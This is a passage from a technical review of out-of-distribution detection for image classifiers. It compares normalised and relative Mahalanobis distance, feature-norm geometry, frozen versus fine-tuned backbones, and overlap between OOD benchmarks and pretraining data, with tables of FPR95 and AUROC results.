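| ConvNeXtV2-B, with ImageNet-21k | 25.0 | 21.0 | 30.3 | 22.4 |
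| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k only | 49.5 | 52.0 | 69.9 | 61.0 |
| AugReg ViT-B, with ImageNet-21k | 25.7 | 28.3 | 31.3 | 35.7 |
| AugReg ViT-L, with ImageNet-21k | 21.0 | 23.9 | 24.2 | 28.9 |
| Average of all 44 | 42.5 | 34.9 | 53.8 | 42.9 |

The improvement was even clearer on the tests with synthetic images. A CLIP-pretrained ViT failed 14 of the 17 tests with plain Mahalanobis distance and none after normalisation. A SwinV2 model went from 10 failures to none.

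Normalisation also brings the features closer to the two assumptions, though the features are still not truly Gaussian. On SwinV2-B, the squared relative difference between class variances and the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12, and the number of classes that false alarms came from rose from 634 to 728, still well short of 900.

Only three of the 44 models got worse on the five-set average after normalisation, and all three are in the table. The two AugReg models already had regular feature lengths, so normalisation had little to correct. The small variation left in their lengths may have been useful to the detector, though Müller and Hein did not test this. The third model, the ordinary ResNet-50, improved its FPR95 from 75.5% to 65.4% on the near-OOD sets but worsened from about 32% to 43% on the far-OOD sets.

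Other density-based detectors have the same weakness. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) replaces the Gaussians with a neural network that learns the density of ID features. The paper notes that a perfect photograph of a cat can look OOD to such a detector just because its feature vector is unusually long. Training the network on normalised features solved this too, so the rigid shape of a Gaussian is not the only cause of the problem.

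### An independent check

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores and found that how much normalisation helps depends on the benchmark. On ImageNet, normalised Mahalanobis distance was the best score in 34% of comparisons, more often than any other, while the plain version was best in 6%.

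On smaller datasets such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, normalisation improved Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on a convolutional network and 61% on a fine-tuned ViT, but the normalised score was rarely among the best detectors. Müller and Hein had better results on CIFAR-100, where normalisation lowered average FPR95 from 52.5% to 44.1% over eight networks and gave the best average of the scores they compared. Normalisation usually improved Mahalanobis distance in both studies. They ranked the normalised score differently, but they also used different networks, competing scores and measures, so the rankings don't directly contradict each other.

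Normalised Mahalanobis distance also ignores the distances to all but the nearest class. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) adds a term for how much an input's distances to the different class means vary. ID features tend to be close to one class mean and far from the others, while OOD features are more nearly equidistant. In the worked example, before scaling, the ID image's squared distances to the two means are 7.1 and 47.1, and the OOD image's are both 6.4. On ImageNet, the combined score had the best AUROC and FPR95 of the methods tested, averaged over a ResNet-50, a Swin-B and a ViT-B.

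### Broken assumptions don't rank the backbones

Müller and Hein's results give little evidence that Mahalanobis distance fails mainly because of unequal class variances. If that were the main cause, backbones with more unequal variances should be worse detectors. They report a measure of how unequal the variances are for 11 classifiers, and its rank correlation with FPR95 on NINCO is only about 0.08.

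ConvNeXtV2-B with ImageNet-21k pretraining has one of the highest values, 0.23, but the lowest FPR95 of the 11 models, 30.3%. The second fine-tune of the AugReg checkpoint has a value of 0.14 and the highest FPR95, 69.8%. Normalisation improves both models, so irregular lengths do harm detection on a given backbone. But a backbone can violate the shared-covariance assumption badly and still separate ID from OOD images well, presumably because its OOD features are so far away that the poor fit doesn't matter.

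### Directions, dimensions and slopes

Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of the ID features that would predict how well Mahalanobis distance works on a backbone. They begin by splitting the score into separate directions. Let $u_i$ be the eigenvectors of the shared covariance, which are perpendicular directions along which the features vary independently of one another in the linear sense, and let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along each. Then

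$$M_c(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\left(u_i \cdot (z - \mu_c)\right)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

Because each term is divided by $\lambda_i$, the directions in which ID features hardly vary can dominate the total.

The directions that the distance score needs depend on the backbone. When Janiak and colleagues recomputed the score with only some of the directions, a few backbones came close to their best FPR95 with a small number of high-variance directions, while others needed most of the directions. A ViT trained only on ImageNet-21k did best with mainly low-variance directions. A large average difference between ID and OOD images did not guarantee good detection. BEiTv2 fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k had larger differences in many directions than the version fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k, but it detected OOD images no better.

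Their predictor combines two measurements of the ID features. The first is local intrinsic dimensionality, the number of directions in which the features spread out around a typical point. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number of neighbours inside it, so the local dimensionality is 2, even if the sheet sits in a space with 768 dimensions. If $r_j$ is the distance from $z$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is

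$$m(z) = -\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1},$$

with $k = 50$. Averaging over the dataset gives a single value, $m$.

The second measurement is the within-class spectral slope. Janiak and colleagues sort the variances $\lambda_i$ from largest to smallest and fit a straight line to their logarithms:

$$\log \lambda_i \approx a + s\,i.$$

The slope $s$ is negative, and $|s|$ measures how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next. With 768 directions, $|s| = 0.01$ makes the largest fitted variance about 2,100 times the smallest. If $|s| = 0.005$, the largest is only about 46 times the smallest, so the Mahalanobis formula weights the directions much more evenly.

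Backbones with a lower product $m|s|$ tended to have better detection with plain, relative and label-free Mahalanobis distance. The product would be useful to a developer because computing it requires no OOD images. The relationship also fits the formula for the score, since a gentle slope keeps a few low-variance directions from getting very large weights.

Janiak and colleagues' explanation for the product is less convincing. They describe a trade-off in which compact classes matter more when features have few local dimensions than when they have many. They also treat a steep slope as a sign of compact classes, which they say help detection. But a steep slope raises the product, and a higher product was correlated with worse detection, so their explanation doesn't match the direction of the correlation.

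The predictor also needs testing on new backbones. Janiak and colleagues list 10 spectral measurements, each applicable to three matrices, and two measurements of dimensionality. Some combination of these could correlate strongly with detection performance by chance, because there are only about 20 backbones and many come from the same families.

### An adjustable exponent on the norm

Scaling to length one discards the norm completely, but a detector could also keep part of it. Janiak and colleagues transform each feature vector by

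$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert^{\beta}},$$

which keeps its direction and changes its length to $\lVert z \rVert^{1-\beta}$. With $\beta = 0$ the vector is unchanged, and with $\beta = 1$ it has length one. With $\beta = 0.5$, vectors of length 4 and 25 become vectors of length 2 and 5, so they still differ but by much less. A negative exponent exaggerates the differences, and an exponent above 1 makes the longest vectors the shortest.

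The best exponent varied widely across backbones and OOD sets. To choose one without OOD data, Janiak and colleagues calculate $m|s|$ for exponents from −2 to 2 and look for a peak or trough between the two ends. They select the exponent at which $m|s|$ differs most from the average of its two end values.

Selecting the exponent gives a small gain over ordinary normalisation. Over 12 backbones fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, average FPR95 was 37.2% with unchanged features, 36.0% with features normalised to length one and 35.3% with the selected exponent. The selected exponent beat both fixed choices on seven of the 12 backbones. On a large EVA02 model outside this group, it did worse than both, with an FPR95 of 40.2%, compared with 37.0% for unchanged features and 37.8% for normalised features.

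The selection rule is also hard to reconcile with the predictor. Detection tended to be better on backbones with a low product, but within one backbone the rule usually selects the exponent with the highest product. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the two relationships can differ. If they do, the product is not a general measure of feature quality, and the rule works for some other reason.

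They suggest that the connection is the stability of the scores on ID images. If $\delta = z - \mu_c$ is the deviation from the class mean, the score is exactly

$$M_c(z) = \lVert \delta \rVert^2 \cdot W(z), \qquad W(z) = \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}{\lVert \delta \rVert^2}.$$

The first factor is the size of the deviation. The second depends only on its direction and is large when the deviation lies along low-variance directions. Scores on ID images can therefore vary with the size or direction of the deviation, and in practice the two kinds of variation partly cancel.

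Experiments confirmed this arithmetic. For example, rotating the deviations at random changed the variability of $W$ but not of the sizes. These experiments altered the scores' variability but did not show that a lower $m|s|$ makes a backbone better at detection, so the evidence linking geometry to detection is correlational. Within individual backbones, a fitted formula based on dimensionality, slope and the straightness of the spectrum had a median rank correlation of only 0.54 with the variability of the scores, and the correlation differed greatly between backbones.

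### Can geometry choose the detector?

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested a similar idea more strictly, using measurements from one set of networks to choose scores for another. They used eight measures of neural collapse, such as how tightly classes cluster and how evenly the class means are spaced. Networks with similar measurements tended to have similar rankings of scores, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.70.

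They then trained a simple model to recommend a shortlist of scores from the eight measurements alone. It learned from VGG-13 and made recommendations for ResNet-18, both convolutional networks. The average gap between the best score on its shortlist and the best of all 22 was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single fixed choice.

However, the recommendations were only about as good as random shortlists of the same length on the backbones that matter most here, the 47 ImageNet models and the fine-tuned ViTs. Geometry may still determine which score works on those models, but these eight measurements did not capture it in a form that transfers. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest training networks with controlled degrees of collapse and checking whether the best scores change as expected, which would test cause and effect directly.

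### From training losses to norms and clusters

Some effects of training losses on feature geometry can be derived mathematically. Explanations of how a pretraining objective makes Mahalanobis distance succeed or fail are mostly conjecture, partly because most of the tested backbones were also trained on labels after pretraining.

Supervised training with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, favors long feature vectors. Doubling a feature vector doubles all its logits, apart from the offsets. Logits of 2 and 1 give the first of two classes a probability of 73%, while logits of 4 and 2 give it 88%. If the first class is correct, the longer vector has the lower loss. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) describes this pressure on both the features and the class weights. The pressure explains why norms grow, but not why they would grow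 unevenly on SwinV2-B and evenly on the AugReg ViT-B.

Long supervised training also tends towards neural collapse. In the ideal case, each class shrinks to a point, and the class means are equally far from the overall average and from each other. Kim and Yoon note that 1,000 such means need at least 999 dimensions, so a ViT-B, with 768, can't reach this arrangement on ImageNet-1k. This limit doesn't explain the contrast between the two backbones, because SwinV2-B has enough dimensions but still has the less regular features.

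It is also unclear whether more collapse helps OOD detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) argues that a loss pulling each class towards its centre hurts detection. Harun and colleagues had earlier controlled the degree of collapse during training and found that more collapse helped, according to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier.

Contrastive losses compare only the directions of vectors, but they can still affect length. Changing the length alone leaves the loss the same, so the gradient $g$ is perpendicular to $z$. After a training step of size $\gamma$ applied directly to the vector, Pythagoras' theorem gives

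$$\lVert z' \rVert^2 = \lVert z \rVert^2 + \gamma^2 \lVert g \rVert^2,$$

so the vector can't get shorter. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, used this to explain why familiar images have longer features. In their simulations, classes that appeared more often received more updates and grew longer. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 with two self-supervised methods, SimCLR and SimSiam, CIFAR-100 images had shorter features than CIFAR-10 images, and the reverse held for networks trained on CIFAR-100.

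The proof doesn't fully apply to a real network, because training changes weights that all images share. Draganov and colleagues found that features could even shrink during SimSiam training. Still, their results plausibly explain why the supervised contrastive ResNet-50 failed, since its loss doesn't directly penalize unequal lengths. The fall in its FPR95 from 95.5% to 44.5% shows that length caused most of the failure, but not that the contrastive loss made the lengths irregular.

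In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) directly measured the 512-number output of a CLIP ViT-B/32 before its usual scaling to length one. The image features formed a thin, tilted, oval shell centred well away from the origin. Measured from that centre, their lengths varied by only about 6%. Features of common subjects pointed closer to the average direction than those of rare ones, which Levi and Gilboa attribute to the contrastive loss. Pushing apart images and captions that actually match is harmful, and such accidental matches are more frequent for common subjects.

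These measurements cast some doubt on the simple explanation that CLIP's loss produces very uneven lengths. But they cover all images together rather than each class separately, and they describe CLIP's original output, whereas the CLIP models that Müller and Hein tested had been trained further on ImageNet labels.

There is even less evidence for the other self-supervised objectives. On the frozen DINOv2 backbone that Janiak and colleagues tested, normalisation slightly raised average FPR95, from 33.8% to 34.5%, so feature-vector length was apparently not a problem. View matching might produce regular lengths, but a result from one model isn't enough to establish that. On EVA02 before any training on labels, normalisation lowered FPR95 from 53.4% to 44.6%. A masked-modelling loss scores predictions for hidden patches, so it may do little to directly control the length of an image's overall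 feature vector or how tightly a class clusters, though this is also a conjecture.

Fine-tuning can have a larger effect than any of these objectives. Two of the ViT-Bs share pretrained weights, but only the second fine-tuned model has irregular feature lengths, so the fine-tuning recipe must cause the difference. Even after normalisation, the second model's FPR95 on NINCO is 10 points higher than the AugReg model's, so fine-tuning must also have changed the features' directions.

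## Is it better to fine-tune the backbone or leave it frozen?

The benefit of fine-tuning depends on the backbone and the detection score. For supervised backbones, it greatly improves detection with plain Mahalanobis distance but helps much less with relative Mahalanobis distance. The best recent self-supervised backbones perform nearly as well frozen as fine-tuned detectors do, and ordinary fine-tuning can make their confidence scores worse.

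### What fine-tuning adds and removes

Fine-tuning on ID labels trains a backbone to separate the ID classes, but not to keep any other information. Suppose a frozen backbone produces two numbers per photograph. Robins are centred at (−2, 0) and blackbirds at (2, 0), both with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The second number records a trait that the two species share. One OOD bird, at (0, 0), looks halfway between the species. Another, at (2, 4), differs from a typical blackbird only in the shared trait. Their squared Mahalanobis distances to the nearest centre are 4 and 16, so a threshold of about 5.6, which accepts 95% of ID photographs, detects only the second bird.

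Now suppose fine-tuning moves the two centres to −4 and 4 without widening the classes, and the backbone stops recording the trait. The first bird is still halfway between the centres, but its squared distance to each is now 16, so the detector catches it. The second bird is now at the blackbird centre, so no score computed from the backbone's features can detect it.

Fine-tuning might also shrink the second number without reducing it to zero. This would not affect Mahalanobis distance, because it divides by the ID spread, which shrinks by the same factor. Nearest-neighbour distance would get worse at detecting OOD inputs because it doesn't divide by the spread.

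Janiak and colleagues report that fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k tends to move class means apart while preserving the spread within classes, which is the helpful effect in this example. It is harder to measure how much useful information fine-tuning erases, because that depends on which OOD inputs appear.

### The case for fine-tuning

In 2021, Fort and colleagues argued that fine-tuning is important for near-OOD detection. They plotted a ViT's features for two CIFAR-100 classes, sunflowers and turtles, and one OOD class, automobiles. The classes were already well separated before fine-tuning, but Mahalanobis distance clearly marked the automobiles as outliers only after the model was fine-tuned on CIFAR-100.

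To measure the difference, they trained the linear classifier described earlier, which uses a few known outliers, on the hybrid network's features before and after fine-tuning. The table gives AUROC in percent for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

| CIFAR-10 examples per class | Frozen features | Fine-tuned features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.7 | 98.7 |
| 10 | 95.7 | 99.5 |
| 100 | 97.7 | 99.7 |

One example per class with fine-tuned features works better than 100 with frozen ones. The frozen features evidently contain most of the necessary information, but a linear classifier needs many more examples to use it. Fine-tuning also helped with bacterial DNA, where 100 examples per OOD class gave 82.2% without it and 88.5% with it.

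Müller and Hein made a larger comparison, of 27 ImageNet-21k networks before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k. With Mahalanobis distance, all 27 did better on NINCO after fine-tuning, at both learning rates. At the lower learning rate, average FPR95 fell from 60% to 35%, and individual networks improved by 5 to 54 points.

A network's performance when frozen was a poor predictor of its performance after fine-tuning. Two networks had FPR95s of 38.6% and 84.4% when frozen, but 29.4% and 30.9% after fine-tuning. At the higher learning rate, fine-tuning made four of the 27 networks worse on synthetic images.

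This is strong evidence for fine-tuning when the backbone is a supervised ViT and the score is plain Mahalanobis distance. Müller and Hein could not make the same comparison using confidence scores, because the pretrained networks classify images into the 21,000 classes of ImageNet-21k instead of the 1,000 ID classes.

### Changing the score instead of the backbone

Relative Mahalanobis distance can achieve much of the same improvement without fine-tuning. The next table uses Janiak and colleagues' results for three backbones before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k. It gives FPR95 in percent on NINCO and averaged over the five OOD sets.

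| Backbone | Fine-tuned? | NINCO, plain | NINCO, relative | Five sets, plain | Five sets, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg ViT-B, ImageNet-21k labels | No | 64.1 | 45.1 | 53.2 | 39.8 |
| AugReg ViT-B, ImageNet-21k labels | Yes | 40.5 | 42.5 | 35.7 | 37.6 |
| EVA02-B, ImageNet-21k labels | No | 63.8 | 39.3 | 56.5 | 36.7 |
| EVA02-B, ImageNet-21k labels | Yes | 42.4 | 42.5 | 40.8 | 40.3 |
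| EVA02-B, no labels | No | 69.1 | 51.5 | 53.4 | 44.0 |
| EVA02-B, no labels | Yes | 41.8 | 43.1 | 37.6 | 40.3 |

Fine-tuning lowers the AugReg model's FPR95 on NINCO by 24 points with plain Mahalanobis distance, but by less than three with the relative version. EVA02 with ImageNet-21k labels does slightly better without fine-tuning, whichever of the two scores is used for the fine-tuned model.

A likely reason is that a backbone trained on 21,000 classes learns many distinctions that don't matter for the 1,000 ID classes, and the relative version cancels much of that variation. These backbones also had an advantage because ImageNet-21k includes nearly all the ImageNet-1k classes, so they had already learned to separate them.

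The correction works less well on backbones trained without labels. With the relative score, EVA02 trained without labels is still eight points behind its fine-tuned version on NINCO, although the fine-tuned version also processes larger images. On frozen DINOv2, the correction makes detection worse, raising FPR95 on NINCO from 42.4% to 57.7%. Developers who keep the backbone frozen therefore still have to choose the score carefully.

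Broader labels can also be more useful than ID labels. Two BEiTv2 models in the same study had the same masked pretraining, but one was then trained on ImageNet-1k labels and the other on ImageNet-21k labels. With relative Mahalanobis distance, FPR95 on NINCO is 45.6% for the first and 33.9% for the second. The second was also trained on many more images, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

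### How close frozen features can get

Barkley and colleagues tested the 2021 view with newer backbones. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset and CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution dataset, a frozen DINOv3-L reached an AUROC of 94.3% using ReSCOPED, their label-free local detector. Fort and colleagues' fine-tuned transformers had reached 95.5% and 96.2% using a score that also used class labels. With the datasets swapped, the frozen model reached 97.0% using label-free Mahalanobis distance, compared with 98.4% and 98.5% for the fine-tuned models.

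However, the frozen model had other advantages. DINOv3-L has more than three times as many parameters as a ViT-B, and its pretraining is several years newer. Barkley and colleagues did not fine-tune it, so they don't show whether fine-tuning would have improved it. A frozen supervised ViT-B reached only 86.9% with CIFAR-10 as ID. The 2021 view therefore seems right for the backbones available at the time but too broad as a general rule.

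Their language results also show that a larger frozen model can be competitive with a smaller adapted one. In earlier experiments that they cite, frozen BERT with a Mahalanobis-based score had an AUROC of 76.7% on CLINC150's virtual-assistant requests and 93.3% on SST's film reviews. Further masked-word training on ID text added about one point or less. Adding a second task, distinguishing ID text from an auxiliary collection, raised AUROC to 82.1% and 98.1%. Frozen Qwen3-4B with label-free Mahalanobis distance reached 90.3% and 95.1%, so it beat the adapted BERT on CLINC150 but not on SST.

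Freezing also has practical benefits. One copy of the backbone can serve several applications, each with its own small detector. ReSCOPED's detector has about 8 million parameters and trains in two minutes on a single GPU. With a language model, the detector can use features the model already computes as it processes a prompt, so a system can reject an unsuitable request before generating any of the answer. This check adds about 5.4 milliseconds with Qwen3-4B.

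### Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet-1k

When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a base-size DINOv2 on ImageNet-1k, detection got worse on three of the four OOD sets. To keep training stable, they first trained only the classification head for three epochs, then trained the network for 40 epochs with ordinary cross-entropy. The table gives FPR95 in percent before and after fine-tuning.

| OOD set | Nearest neighbour, frozen | Nearest neighbour, fine-tuned | Max. softmax, frozen | Max. softmax, fine-tuned |
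|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 3.0 | 5.7 | 9.1 | 25.0 |
| SUN | 36.0 | 36.4 | 49.5 | 53.7 |
| Places | 42.8 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 57.1 |
| Textures | 35.3 | 28.0 | 52.3 | 48.8 |
| Average | 29.3 | 28.3 | 40.9 | 46.1 |

With nearest-neighbour distance, the changes on SUN and Places are about half a point, small enough to be chance. The improvement on Textures outweighs all three declines combined, so average FPR95 improves slightly, while average AUROC worsens slightly, from 92.4% to 92.2%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that simple fine-tuning harms detection because the backbone loses some of its ability to generalise, but these results suggest no overall change.

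The softmax results support their conclusion better. Fine-tuning made softmax confidence less reliable for detecting OOD inputs, raising average FPR95 by about five points and almost tripling it on iNaturalist. This happened even though accuracy on ImageNet-1k rose from 81.7% to 86.0%.

A different form of fine-tuning did improve detection. Zhao and colleagues grouped similar ID classes and gave each group its own copy of the network's last block. Each copy learns to recognise its group's classes and label everything else "other", and a small routing layer sends each image to one copy. This lowered average FPR95 to 22.6%, and a modified way of blending training images lowered it further, to 17.0%. The combined method beat the frozen backbone on all four sets.

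Some of this gain may come from the "other" label, which trains each copy to reject images from outside its group. That is close to the detection task itself, whereas ordinary fine-tuning never gives the network an image it should reject. The blending also needed a penalty to limit the growth of feature norms. FPR95 was 23.9% with the penalty and 30.4% without it, which is slightly worse than the frozen backbone.

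### Training only the prompts or an adapter

Several methods use ID labels without changing the backbone. The simplest is a linear probe, which trains only the final layer. The features don't change, so distance scores stay the same, but the probe makes confidence scores available. With the giant CLIP model discussed earlier, the energy score from a linear layer trained on labelled images beat MCM by seven AUROC points on NINCO.

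*How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (Ming and Li, 2023) tested two other approaches on CLIP-B/16, with 16 labelled images per ID class. Both keep the image and text encoders frozen.

Prompt learning replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors that training can adjust. In a method called CoOp, the prompt for class $k$ is

$$t_k = [v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, w_k],$$

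where $w_k$ represents the class name and all classes share the four learned vectors $v_i$. CoCoOp adds a small network that adjusts these vectors for each image.

Adapters instead compare the test image with stored features of the labelled images. If $s_k$ is the image's similarity to the name of class $k$ and $s_{k,d}$ its similarity to the $d$-th of $D$ stored images, TipAdaptor computes

$$s_k + \frac{\alpha}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} e^{-\beta(1 - s_{k,d})}.$$

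$\alpha$ sets the weight of the stored images, and $\beta$ sets how quickly their influence fades with distance. TipAdaptor requires no training. A variant, TipAdaptorF, trains the stored features.

The table uses Caltech-101, a collection of varied object classes, as the ID dataset. Results are averaged over four OOD datasets, iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. The score is the largest class similarity, without a softmax.

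| Method | Trained part | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with class names | None | 38.0 | 92.8 |
| TipAdaptor | None | 13.9 | 97.6 |
| TipAdaptorF | Stored image features | 14.8 | 97.0 |
| CoOp | Prompt vectors | 8.4 | 98.0 |
| CoCoOp | Prompt vectors and a small network | 5.9 | 98.6 |

All four methods help greatly, but TipAdaptor achieves three quarters of CoCoOp's reduction in FPR95 with only labelled images and no training. Training its stored features makes it slightly worse. The starting point of 38.0% may also be unusually weak, because the largest similarity without a softmax was a poor score for CLIP on ImageNet-1k.

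With food, pets or cars as ID, CLIP already had an average FPR95 of 1.2% or less, so these tests left little room for improvement. The OOD sets are also mostly far from the ID classes. Learned prompts might help less with near-OOD inputs, because they change only the text vectors. A parakeet's image vector stays the same, so prompt learning can't add or remove information about parakeets.

### Does the number of ID classes matter?

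Zhao and colleagues argue that fine-tuning becomes harder as the number of ID classes grows, because the boundaries between ID and OOD inputs become more complicated. With nearest-neighbour distance, their fine-tuned DINOv2 had an average FPR95 of 13.4% with 100 ImageNet classes as ID and 28.3% with all 1,000. But they give no frozen result for the 100 classes, and detection may be easier with fewer classes even without fine-tuning, since an OOD image has fewer chances to resemble one of them.

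Fine-tuning could also be riskier with few classes, because fitting the labels then requires fewer distinctions. The earlier network trained on only airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs much the same features as cats. But that network was trained from scratch, and a pretrained backbone may keep the distinctions it already makes if fine-tuning is short and gentle. To measure how the number of classes affects a pretrained backbone, someone would need to fine-tune the same backbone on different numbers of classes and compare each version with the frozen one on the same test.

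### Why fine-tuning can change the ranking of objectives

Fine-tuning different backbones on the same labels makes their features more alike. Janiak and colleagues tested six base-size models trained with only ImageNet-1k labels, after pretraining that ranged from none to masked modelling and CLIP. With plain Mahalanobis distance, their average FPR95s ranged from 37.6% to 45.7%, compared with 33.8% to 56.5% for the five models without ImageNet-1k fine-tuning. Those five also differ in pretraining data, but comparing backbones after fine-tuning would still hide much of the variation among frozen ones.

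The ranking of backbones can also reverse between fine-tuned and frozen use. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, Fort and colleagues' supervised ViT beat the original DINO by about four points at similar accuracy. Barkley and colleagues used frozen features with CIFAR-10 as ID and found that DINO beat the supervised ViT, by 89.5% to 86.9% with label-free Mahalanobis distance and by 81.9% to 75.9% with ReSCOPED. The two studies used different ID datasets and scores, so fine-tuning may not be the only cause of the reversal.

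Fine-tuning changes masked-modelling backbones the most. In the MOOD experiments, with ImageNet-30 as ID, masked-only features were no better than chance, but fine-tuning on the ID labels raised AUROC to 93.7%. Fine-tuning changed DINOv2's nearest-neighbour results little, perhaps because its view-matching objective already groups images by content. Testing frozen features would therefore rule out a masked backbone that could become a very good detector after fine-tuning, while testing after fine-tuning could understate DINOv2's advantage for developers without labels.

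## Do the gains hold when the pretraining data did not contain the novel classes?

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k still improves detection of classes that ImageNet-21k doesn't contain, but the most direct test covers only nine such classes. Prior exposure to the novel classes matters more in comparisons between pretraining objectives, because supervised backbones can gain an extra advantage on classes whose labels they learned in pretraining.

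Two faults can distort a test. An image labelled OOD may show an ID class, such as a robin in the background of a photograph of a fence, in which case the test penalises detectors for correct answers. The OOD class may also be new to the bird app but present in its backbone's pretraining data, which might include thousands of photographs of parakeets. This can make a detector look better or worse than it would be on a class that is also absent from the pretraining data.

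### ID objects in OOD test sets

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the OOD sets commonly used with ImageNet-1k. It counted an image as ID if it showed an object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background, and ignored unclear cases.

| Test set | Images showing an ID object (%) |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 |
| Species | 57.0 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 |
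| Textures | 25.6 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 |

Sometimes the class names overlap. Places has a "hayfield" category, for example, and ImageNet-1k has a "hay" class. Other categories happen to include images of ID objects. The "striped" category of Textures often shows zebras, which are an ImageNet-1k class, so some of the confident predictions on "striped" images may be correct. This weakens one of the examples that Li and colleagues use against confidence scores.

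Even a detector that recognised every ID object would score poorly on these sets. If it accepted 95% of the mislabelled images, as it does other ID images, its FPR95 would be about 57% on Places and 40% on SSB-hard. Frozen DINOv2 with nearest-neighbour distance had a lower FPR95 on Places, 42.8%, presumably because it rejected many images that contain ID objects. On the five-set average used for the 44 ImageNet classifiers, the ideal detector would score about 14%. The best real one scored 17.7%, so its room for improvement is about 4 points rather than 17.7.

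The mislabelled images can also make differences between scores look smaller. On the Species sample, an EfficientNetV2-M trained only on ImageNet-1k had an FPR95 of 72.0% with maximum softmax probability and 68.2% with Mahalanobis distance. After Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the images with ID objects, the figures fell to 52.9% and 41.9%, so Mahalanobis distance's advantage grew from about 4 points to 11.

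### How NINCO was cleaned

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO to avoid this problem. They took candidate classes from existing collections and websites, mostly species photographed for iNaturalist, and checked each against dictionary definitions, taxonomy and Wikipedia. They rejected a class if it fitted any keyword for an ImageNet-1k class. For example, they rejected Sumatran orangutans because one keyword is "orangutan", even though another names only the Bornean species. They kept northern elephant seals because they are not sea lions.

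The three researchers then looked at every image themselves. To help remember the 1,000 classes, they displayed a ViT's top five predictions beside each image. They removed an image if an ID object was even partly visible, if they couldn't decide, or if the OOD object was missing, as in photographs of animal tracks. This left 5,879 images in 64 classes.

Li and colleagues used ImageNet-OOD in their scaling test. Like NINCO, it is hand-cleaned. It has 31,807 images from 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

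### Novel classes in the pretraining data

Removing ID objects does not fix the second fault. SSB-hard is drawn entirely from ImageNet-21k, so a backbone pretrained on those labels has usually been trained to recognize the classes that the benchmark treats as novel. NINCO has the same problem to a lesser degree. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared its classes with the predictions of an ImageNet-21k classifier and found overlap for 55 of the 64. Some of the matches are loose. For example, the California two-spot octopus counts as an overlap because ImageNet-21k has a general octopus class.

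The same objection applies to the early CIFAR results. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, more than 1,000 ImageNet-21k classes overlap with CIFAR-10, so the pretraining data behind the 2021 jump to 96% AUROC already contained the classes treated as novel. In their conference slides, they call it "invalid" to use CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as OOD data for models pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

In their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues require that any OOD images used to train a detector come from different classes than the OOD test images. An earlier version allowed overlap, which they say turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. But they exempt models such as CLIP and DINOv2, whose pretraining data nobody has filtered to remove the test classes.

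### How exposure could help or hurt

Pretraining on a novel class could improve detection because the backbone learns features that separate that class from the ID classes. The earlier network that confused dogs with cats lacked such features because it had never trained on dogs.

Pretraining on the novel classes could hurt detection if familiar objects produce strong responses. As described earlier, self-supervised networks tend to produce longer feature vectors for the kinds of image they trained on, and a longer vector can produce larger logits. The bird app might then label a parakeet "robin" more confidently than it would label a bird the backbone had never seen. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) raises a similar concern, that CLIP may assign an OOD image to an ID class because of categories it learned in pretraining.

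The final detector can also fail to use a distinction that the backbone learned in pretraining. NINCO includes images of Galápagos fur seals, and ImageNet-1k has a class for sea lions but none for fur seals. A ViT trained to classify ImageNet-21k labelled 92% of these images "fur seal" and 6% "sea lion". Yet with a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, Mahalanobis distance classified 98% of the fur seal images as ID. Either fine-tuning removed the distinction or the score gave it too little weight.

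Distance-based detection depends heavily on whether the novel class is also in the reference data, the ID features from which the detector computes its means and covariance. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) tested this with scanned documents. In a faulty version of the test, memos counted as OOD even though the model had trained on them and the reference data included them. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 55.5%, and a detector based on switching off parts of the network had 32.6%, far below chance. After Balachandran deleted the memos and fine-tuned the model again, their AUROCs rose to 93.7% and 91.1%.

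That correction changed both the fine-tuning data and the reference data. A second experiment, on CIFAR, changed only the reference data. Balachandran proposes a warning sign for leaked classes: a classifier trained with the OOD labels separates the class almost perfectly, but no ordinary detector reaches an AUROC of 65%. This sign appeared in 18 of 20 tests when the reference data included the class, and in none of 20 when the class was removed from the reference data and the fine-tuned backbones were kept the same. A distance score can therefore often detect a class that the backbone was trained on, provided the class is absent from the reference data.

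### Nine classes outside ImageNet-21k

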